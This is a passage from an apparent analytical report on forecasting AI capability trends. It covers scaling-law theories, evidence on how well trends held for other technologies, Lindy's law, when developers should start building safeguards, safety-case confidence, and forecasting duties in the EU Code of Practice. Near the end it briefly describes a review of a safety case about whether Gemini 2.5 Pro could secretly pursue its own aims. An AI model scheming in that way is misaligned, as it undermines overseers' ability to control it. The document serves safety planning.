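The geometric account predicts that a trend can break when the data changes or when a different resource becomes scarce. Bahri and colleagues found that adding noise to the images changed the exponent strongly, while merging the 100 categories into broader ones had no visible effect on it. If a developer runs short of text but keeps widening its models, the loss approaches a level set by the text, and each doubling of width halves the remaining gap, so the curve is steep at first and then flattens. Zhao and Ren add that the exponent also depends on how well a design reuses its parameters, so a new design could change the slope.

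Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from skills instead. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a piece or lacks it. Some pieces help with many predictions and others with few. If the k-th most useful piece helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), and models learn the pieces in order of usefulness, then a model with the first n pieces has a loss of

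L = L∞ + A·n^(−α)

The second term is the total weight of everything the model has not yet learned. If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and loss follows a power law in parameters with exponent α.

In one experiment, neural networks learned an artificial task made up of 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 added up to an odd or even number, and some subtasks came up much more often than others. Total loss fell smoothly as a power law, even though the networks learned each subtask suddenly. A smooth loss curve can therefore be an average over many sudden improvements.

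The evidence from real language models is weaker. In the Pythia family, the six smaller models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the seventh and largest did not fit, and Michaud and colleagues left it out when they measured the exponent. They also sorted 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions into groups that seemed to use the same skill. Under the theory, the sizes of these groups should fall with rank at a slope of −1.08, and they measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. On most tokens, loss improved at several model sizes instead of one, which is compatible with the theory only if predicting most tokens uses many skills at once. Michaud and colleagues call the assumption that everything is learned in discrete pieces probably their riskiest.

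The theory also predicts a data exponent of α/(α+1), which is always smaller than the parameter exponent, α. The 2022 law as published comes close, since its parameter exponent of 0.34 gives a predicted data exponent of 0.25, and the fitted value was 0.28. But the later correction made the two exponents about equal, and in the 2020 laws the data exponent is larger. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, and proposes an alternative in which the two exponents are equal. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law in skill frequencies from more basic assumptions, which supports the idea of quanta. But in its version, networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel, so individual jumps would be less abrupt.

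If models learn skills in order of frequency, the loss curve can stay straight while a dangerous skill appears early. Suppose a skill ranks millionth in frequency and a developer adds specialised data that makes it 100 times as common. With α at 0.083, its rank rises to about 14,000, and a model one-seventieth the size can learn it. The effect on total loss would be too small to notice. Michaud and colleagues suggest that forecasters could predict a capability by estimating how often it would help with the training text, but there is no established way to do this for a skill such as planning a cyberattack. The theory also implies that the loss curve will break if the frequencies of rarer skills stop following a power law.

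Both theories predict the same straight line, so the line is not evidence for one over the other. They disagree about whether single skills improve gradually or suddenly, which is what a safety analyst most wants to know. Both relate loss to model size and data, so neither gives a reason to expect a trend over calendar time to continue.

### Local facts and simple curves

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton argues that particular facts about a subject, rather than any universal rule, justify reasoning from past cases to new ones. Ten training runs with the same design, data and tuning support a forecast for an eleventh because researchers know that the runs share a procedure. Ten record-breaking models from different companies may lie on an equally straight line, but the facts that would justify extending it concern budgets, chip factories and research methods.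 On this view, the quality of a forecast depends much more on how well the forecaster knows those facts than on how neat the line is.

A common rival idea is that simpler curves deserve more trust. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, gave it a statistical basis, using a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. A curve with more adjustable constants can bend to follow random noise, which improves its fit to the data at hand and worsens its predictions. Akaike showed that, on average, each constant inflates the fit by a fixed amount, so an analyst can correct for it with

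score = log L − d

where L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting curve and d is now the number of adjustable constants. Suppose a straight line with two constants has a log L of −20, and a wavier curve with six constants has −17. The scores are −22 and −23, so the line should predict better even though the wavier curve fits more closely.

Norton accepts the formula but denies that it reveals a general preference for simplicity in nature. Akaike's derivation assumes that the true curve belongs to the family being fitted, that there are plenty of data, and that new data come from the same process as the old, which may not hold for a larger model. When scaling laws are extrapolated, all of these assumptions can fail. In the earlier example of the analyst who overlooked a floor, the pure power law had one constant fewer than the true curve and fitted noisy data almost as well,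 so it could easily have scored better on the formula despite its poor forecasts. Choosing a simpler curve helps avoid fitting noise, but it doesn't help the analyst predict a floor or bend that is not yet visible in the data.

### The record of other technologies

Even without a theory of why a trend holds, a forecaster can check how often similar trends continued. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected the unit costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They repeatedly chose a past date, fitted six proposed laws to the data up to that date, and compared the forecasts with later costs. One law fitted the past data well but predicted later data badly, a sign of overfitting, so they dropped it from the final comparison.

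Wright's law, in which cost is a power law in the total number of units produced, gave the best forecasts. Moore's law, in its general form of an exponential fall over time, was close behind. The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5 percentage points a year. For household solar electricity, data up to 2009 gave a forecast of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, give or take a factor of about five.

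The two laws nearly tied because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially, and when it does, a power law in production is also an exponential over time. The laws would make different predictions only if that growth stopped, and Nagy and colleagues had few examples of that. AI forecasters have the same difficulty separating trends over time from trends over compute.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast errors should grow. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it moves by an average amount each year plus a random shock, and that the shocks add up. If the forecaster estimates the trend from m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, measured in units of a typical yearly shock, is

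E = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from error in the estimated slope. With a short history, the slope error soon dominates. The table gives the square root of E for histories of seven years (about the length of METR's time-horizon series) and 30 years.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 7 years of data | Typical error with 30 years of data |
|---|---|---|
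| 1 | 1.3 yearly shocks | 1.1 yearly shocks |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 3.8 |

Farmer and Lafond checked the method on more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon in roughly the predicted way, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula gives, because a good or bad year tended to carry over into the next. At long horizons progress was slightly slower than forecast, though the bias was not statistically significant for horizons up to 11 years. These errors include the ones from trends that broke. The record therefore supports extrapolation with wide error bars that grow with the horizon.

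AI only partly belongs to this class. The studies track the cost of a fairly stable unit, such as a kilowatt-hour, and AI capability has no such unit. The nearest equivalent is the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score, which Roodman and Bye found falls 13-fold a year. The fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's data, DNA sequencing, had its cost fall by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies had larger yearly shocks, so AI forecasts should probably have wider error bars than most. AI is too far outside the range of their data to say how much wider.

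The selection of technologies also affects how reliable trends appear. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full period, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. Someone in the middle of a trend does not know whether the technology will end up among those kept or those dropped. Few technologies in the sample could do much of the research on their own successors, as AI systems increasingly can.

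These studies average over many years, so they provide little evidence about sudden jumps. The best evidence on jumps is a search by the research group AI Impacts, which supports Google DeepMind's case for approximate continuity. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that the group examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. About 32 percent of the trends had at least one such event. That is an upper limit for technology in general, because the group chose many of the trends that it suspected contained a jump. On average, each trend had such an event about once in a thousand years. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a jump of that size under the looser definition in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which includes departures from unclear trends.

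Some of the jumps happened when steady progress passed a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster every year after 1903, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919 the first non-stop flight was around four times as fast as the best ocean liner. An observer would have predicted this jump from aircraft speed and range, but not from the crossing record alone. Success at a dangerous task that requires many steps can jump in the same way, after steady improvement on the individual steps.

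Lasting changes in growth rate were more common than large, clear jumps. Grace found at least one sharp change in growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, such a change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. The two AI trends in the collection, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jump, but two is a small sample and both predate modern language models. Changes in growth rate are more relevant to AI forecasts than jumps are, because the trends in time horizons, Anthropic's index and OpenAI's loss all broke that way.

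### How long an unexplained trend should last

People who doubt AI forecasts often point out that every exponential eventually flattens into an S-curve, or sigmoid. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander agreed but replied that this doesn't tell us when a trend will flatten. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off well before they did, and energy forecasters made the same mistake about solar installations. His leading example from AI is the Wharton forecast of METR's time horizons.

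Alexander agrees that understanding the process is the best guide. An epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect, so a forecaster who knows the size of the population can estimate the ceiling before the curve bends. When nobody understands the process, he falls back on Lindy's law, the rule that something will last for about as long as it already has.

The rule follows from one assumption, that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. The share of its life already over is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A trend that has lasted t years will last at least s more only if that share is at most t/(t + s), so

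chance of ending within s years = 1 − t/(t + s)

Alexander dates the present era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. Under the rule, the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent, and the chance that it ends within seven is 50 percent. The median remaining life is therefore seven years, but the average is infinite.

The result depends heavily on the start date chosen for a trend. Alexander applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed shape, and several AI trends have changed shape since 2019.

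| Trend | Age in December 2026 | Chance of a change within two years |
|---|---|---|
| AI scaling in general | 7 years | 22 percent |
| METR's time horizons at the pace since 2024 | about 3 years | 40 percent |
| Anthropic's index at the pace since October 2025 | about 14 months | 63 percent |
| OpenAI's loss at the pace since February 2026 | about 10 months | 71 percent |

The 22 percent therefore applies to the broad claim that AI will keep improving rapidly, not to a forecast that depends on a particular recent slope. A trend can also change shape by accelerating, so the rule does not particularly support expecting a slowdown.

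The rule is a problem for Norton because it appears to justify a forecast without any local facts. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, which defends his theory against a related criticism, cites the philosopher Thomas Kelly's view that such cases are the natural place to challenge the theory. Norton's supporters could answer that the rule relies on a factual assumption, that the observer arrives at a random moment, and that this assumption is doubtful for AI. People started to debate the trend because it had become dramatic, which may have happened at a typical point in its life or near its end.

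A more practical objection is that analysts know much of what has driven the trend, and some of it is running out, such as longer training runs and easy gains from reinforcement learning. Applying a rule meant for cases of ignorance would discard this knowledge, which is the best evidence available. A forecaster who predicts that some new cause will turn up is guessing about inventions, which could take two years or twenty, rather than extrapolating.

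Alexander replies that new causes have often turned up. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology, from propellers to jets, and each took over when the one before reached its limit. Similarly, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved between GPT-4o and o3, but reasoning training took over as the source of gains, so an analyst who had watched only pretraining would have forecast a plateau.

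However, when one source of growth slows, another does not always replace it. The airspeed record stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation of aircraft. Growth in spending on chips slowed after 2018, and no other source of compute made up for it.

The disagreement is about how often a new cause takes over in time when the known ones run out. Suppose the known causes have an even chance of running out within two years. If a new cause takes over in 60 percent of such cases, the trend has a 20 percent chance of ending, close to Alexander's figure. If one takes over in only 20 percent, the chance is 40 percent. Facts about the particular trend can narrow that range, such as whether a promising method already works at small scale and whether companies can still afford to scale it up, but much of that evidence is inside the companies.

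## Setting the weight: what different safety arguments need from a trend

Two forecasters can agree on what to do even if one puts the chance that AI scaling will end within two years at 20 percent and the other at 40 percent. Both think the trend will probably continue, which is reason enough for a company to start work on safeguards. A company that wants to promise that no dangerous ability will appear before a certain date needs much more confidence in the trend than either forecaster has.

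### Warnings and reassurances

A modest probability can justify a warning if the harm would be large and preparing for it would take few resources. A reassurance has to hold on nearly every path progress might take, because a single jump above the trend would make it wrong.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives a 0.1 percent probability of catastrophe over the period of deployment as an example of an acceptable limit. If a trend break would bring a dangerous ability before the safeguards are ready, and one such break in ten would end in catastrophe, the chance of a break has to be below 1 percent to meet that limit. Clymer and colleagues want lower limits for worse outcomes, as in aviation, so 1 percent would be too high for the most extreme harms.

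A company that repeats a reassurance also has to be right every time. If each six-month reassurance has a 95 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all ten hold over five years is about 60 percent.

The evidence a warning needs also depends on the action it is meant to justify. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds for rules that only require developers to register large models with the government, because such rules have little downside. It accepts that limits on deployment require careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can adapt. A trend that is too uncertain to justify a ban can therefore still justify requiring developers to disclose information.

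### When to start building a safeguard

Suppose AI becomes dangerous in some respect at ten times today's time horizon, and a safeguard takes 18 months to build. Reaching that level takes 3.3 doublings, which is 23 months at the long-run doubling time of seven months and 12 months at METR's November figure of 3.6 months.

On the slow path, the developer can wait five months and still finish in time. On the fast path, it is already late. A safeguard started today would arrive six months after the danger, and one started in five months would arrive 11 months after it. Let the cost of starting five months earlier than necessary be 1, and let R be the cost of the five extra months without protection. If p is the probability of the fast path, starting now has the lower expected cost when

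p·R > 1 − p, or p > 1/(R + 1)

If being late is 20 times as bad as starting needlessly, the developer should start now if the probability of the fast path is above 1 in 21, or 4.8 percent. A lower probability would be hard to defend, because the fast path is the pace METR measured in November. Even under Lindy's law, a pace that has lasted about three years has a 75 percent chance of lasting another year.

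Even if the developer starts now, it would still have six months without protection on the fast path. It would need a stopgap for that period, such as restricting who can use its models.

Waiting five months is less attractive because one new measurement of similar quality to METR's recent ones could not show which path AI was on. By then, the horizon would have grown 1.6-fold on the slow path and 2.6-fold on the fast one, and METR's intervals for recent models are far wider than that difference.

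Progress might also stall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It describes all four as plausible and reports little agreement among experts on which is most likely.

If the trend stalls, the developer never needs the safeguard, so the whole cost of building it is wasted. Suppose that cost is 5, and assume, generously, that a developer who waited would recognise the stall in time to avoid paying it. If the stall has probability s, the condition for starting now becomes p > (1 + 4s)/(R + 1).

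| Cost of being late (R) | Required p, no stall | Required p, 20 percent chance of a stall | Required p, 40 percent chance of a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 percent | 30 percent | 43 percent |
| 20 | 4.8 percent | 8.6 percent | 12 percent |
| 100 | 1.0 percent | 1.8 percent | 2.6 percent |

The safety report also describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20 percent among AI forecasting experts and 8 percent among superforecasters, who are skilled general forecasters. That question differs from the one in the example, but suppose the two groups gave the same answers for the fast path. With R at 20 and no chance of a stall, both groups would start now, so their disagreement would not matter. With a 40 percent chance of a stall, the AI experts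 would start now and the superforecasters would wait, so a better estimate would be worth the effort to get.

### The case against leaning on precaution

Officials who follow a rule of acting on small probabilities will usually act needlessly. When the probability is 1 in 21, 20 of every 21 alarms are false, and officials who have acted on several false alarms may ignore the next one. This lost credibility is part of the harm of starting needlessly. If it doubles that harm, the required probability in the basic example rises from 4.8 to 9.1 percent. Forecasters can limit the damage by stating the odds with each alarm, so that people judge them by how often alarms with those odds come true. But judging them this way requires many forecasts, and there are few about catastrophes.

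Delaying AI progress also has drawbacks. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks at present. He argues that the benefits of AI progress are certain, while there is no consensus that the risks exist. Critics of early regulation conclude that governments should wait until they know more.

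The same paper draws a reply from Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, which supports acting before anyone has proved a harm. Sunstein accepts that if a catastrophe is possible and nobody can determine its probability, "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense". *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that the costs of early action, such as extra guardrails after worrying test results, are often linear and additive. This applies to the safeguard in the example, where starting early takes a few months of work. It applies less well to a long halt in development, which could delay medical discoveries or give the lead to a less careful company.

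Waiting for more evidence helps only if it arrives in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report recommends planning for several scenarios.

It also states its forecasts conditionally. In February it forecast that AI would complete software projects lasting hours, at 80 percent success, by 2027 or 2028 if horizons kept doubling every seven months. By November, the 80 percent horizon had probably already reached about seven hours. The forecast was right to be conditional, but a government that had planned around those dates would have been late.

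In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the probabilities themselves, calling such estimates "pseudo-quantification" that makes speculation look like measurement. But a decision-maker who gives no number still relies on one implicitly, and stating it lets others dispute it. For example, if acting too late would be 20 times as bad as acting too early, a developer that waits is acting as if the fast path were less likely than 1 in 21.

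The objection has more force against R, which nobody has measured. Changing R from 5 to 100 lowers the required probability from 17 percent to 1 percent, so an analyst can often get the desired answer by choosing R. Showing the whole table makes this harder to hide. It also favours measures that are worthwhile in most cells, such as early design work that the developer can drop if progress stalls.

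### Confidence in a safety case

Many safety cases use a trend at one step. Clymer and colleagues describe "inability arguments", which hold that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. Tests can support this claim when they are run, but the developer also has to argue that the system will stay too weak throughout its deployment, even as users modify it or it learns. To do this, the developer can keep testing the system, or extrapolate the relationship between training compute and capability to show that the system will stay comfortably below the dangerous level.

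Continued testing protects people only if the developer can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. A developer that publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download can no longer do this, and so loses its best means of correcting a mistake. The safety argument then has to depend much more on the forecast.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to be true. They needed 99.3 percent confidence in each component to reach 95 percent confidence in the conclusion, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. They expected developers to find that level of confidence very hard to reach, especially for judgments about the future. If one component is a trend forecast that deserves 90 percent confidence, the conclusion cannot deserve more than 90 percent,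 however well supported the other six are.

Barrett and colleagues note that several different arguments for the same claim might help. If two arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 percent. Two extrapolations from the same benchmark share many errors, so a direct test of the dangerous ability strengthens the case more than a second extrapolation does.

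The required confidence also rises with the possible harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) accepts simplified models in a safety case if they are "true enough" for the decision. By this standard, a straight line through METR's time horizons may be true enough for planning a research budget but not for skipping a year of tests.

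Developers have an incentive to choose the curve that favours them. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators read the safety case alongside a "risk case", written by outside experts, which argues that the system is dangerous. These experts could look for a curve that fits the same data but undermines the developer's argument.

### Forecasting duties in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union has made forecasting part of a code that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out several duties for developers of the most advanced models:

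- They estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.
- They add a safety margin that allows for capability gains after the assessment and for errors in the assessment itself. The Code mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one thing to consider.
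- They act in advance if a risk is likely to become unacceptable soon.
- They tell regulators under what conditions their safety justification would no longer hold, and report any scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve capabilities.

They also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if something seriously undermines the justification.

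The Code requires companies to examine and explain a trend, and does not assume that the trend will continue. But it lets each company choose its method. One company could extrapolate with a doubling time of seven months and another with 3.6 months, and both might comply if they gave their reasons. METR (2025) offers a template for a company's safety framework that includes a section for these timelines, but a company cannot use a template to determine which rate is right.

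Companies that signed the Code have discussed combining their estimates into an industry-wide forecast, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Averaging would cancel some of the companies' individual errors, but it would not help if they all extrapolated the same trend and that trend broke.

### Tools and what each protects against

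| Tool | Main protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several functional forms, reported side by side | Exposes forecasts that depend on the choice of curve | Every curve may miss a later break |
| Held-out tests of past forecasts | Catch curves that fit well but predict badly | Cover only distances already reached |
| Buffers sized to past errors | Absorb misses of a familiar size | The next miss may be larger |
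| Direct capability tests | Avoid inferring danger from a loosely related measure | Testers may fail to bring out a model's full ability |
| Triggers on observed or expected values | Allow action before slow measurements arrive | Outsiders may be unable to check the expectation |
| Expiry dates | Stop people from relying on old evidence | Conditions may change before the date |
| Powers to revise thresholds | Correct a measure that has drifted away from the danger | Someone has to notice the drift |

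Reporting several curves can lead readers to a very different conclusion than reporting one. From a horizon of 40 hours, a seven-month doubling time gives about 130 hours after a year, and a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 400. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours stays below both. If the danger begins at 400 hours, it arrives in about one year on the 3.6-month curve, about two years on the seven-month curve, and never on the S-curve. A reader who sees only the seven-month forecast would not know that the date depends mainly on the choice of curve.

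A past miss suggests how large a buffer should be. METR's November horizon was nearly seven times what the seven-month trend had predicted 20 months earlier. Spread evenly over those 20 months, the error is about 1.8-fold every six months. The trend itself predicts 1.8-fold growth in six months, so a buffer that covers both must allow for about 3.2-fold growth. This is a minimum, because it is based on a single miss and the next one could be worse.

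Direct tests work best when they measure how close a model is to a dangerous ability. Clymer and colleagues suggest also testing easier versions of the dangerous task to measure this. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, proposes a dual trigger that combines capability results with safety benchmarks. A second measure can reveal a danger that the first misses, although the JRC notes that safety benchmarks are still in development.

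Triggers based on expected values, such as Anthropic's acceleration threshold and the Code's duty to act in advance, give a company more time to respond. But a company that profits from carrying on also has a reason to expect little change. A rule could limit this conflict of interest by taking effect when either the observed or the expected value reaches the threshold, whichever happens first. If the company also published its forecast with a date, outsiders could later check it against what happened.

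A safety case's expiry date should depend on the pace of progress. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives two years as an example of a validity period. At METR's November rate, the horizons of new models would grow about 100-fold in that time, and 1.8-fold in three months. A long period may suit a claim about a model that stays the same, but not one that also covers its successors.

In a fictional example, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues set a three-month limit on their claim about an AI agent that writes code for a robotics company. They also tie the claim to a particular model version, its supporting software and its permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can propose code but cannot add it to the product until it has passed new tests. An expiry date alone would not protect the company from a change on the second day.

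*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies a similar test to a real case. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers objected that the developer was working to create some of the abilities the model would need, such as awareness of its own situation, because they also make AI products more useful. They wanted the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

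Regulators with the power to revise a threshold need someone to watch the trend. The experts who led the drafting of the Code assumed that its rules for the most advanced models would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that the AI Act's compute threshold may soon cover many models behind the frontier, and ask the Commission to use its powers to correct this. They also found that nobody at the EU's AI Office was responsible for tracking frontier developments and working out how they affected the office's work, and they recommended a dedicated foresight unit.
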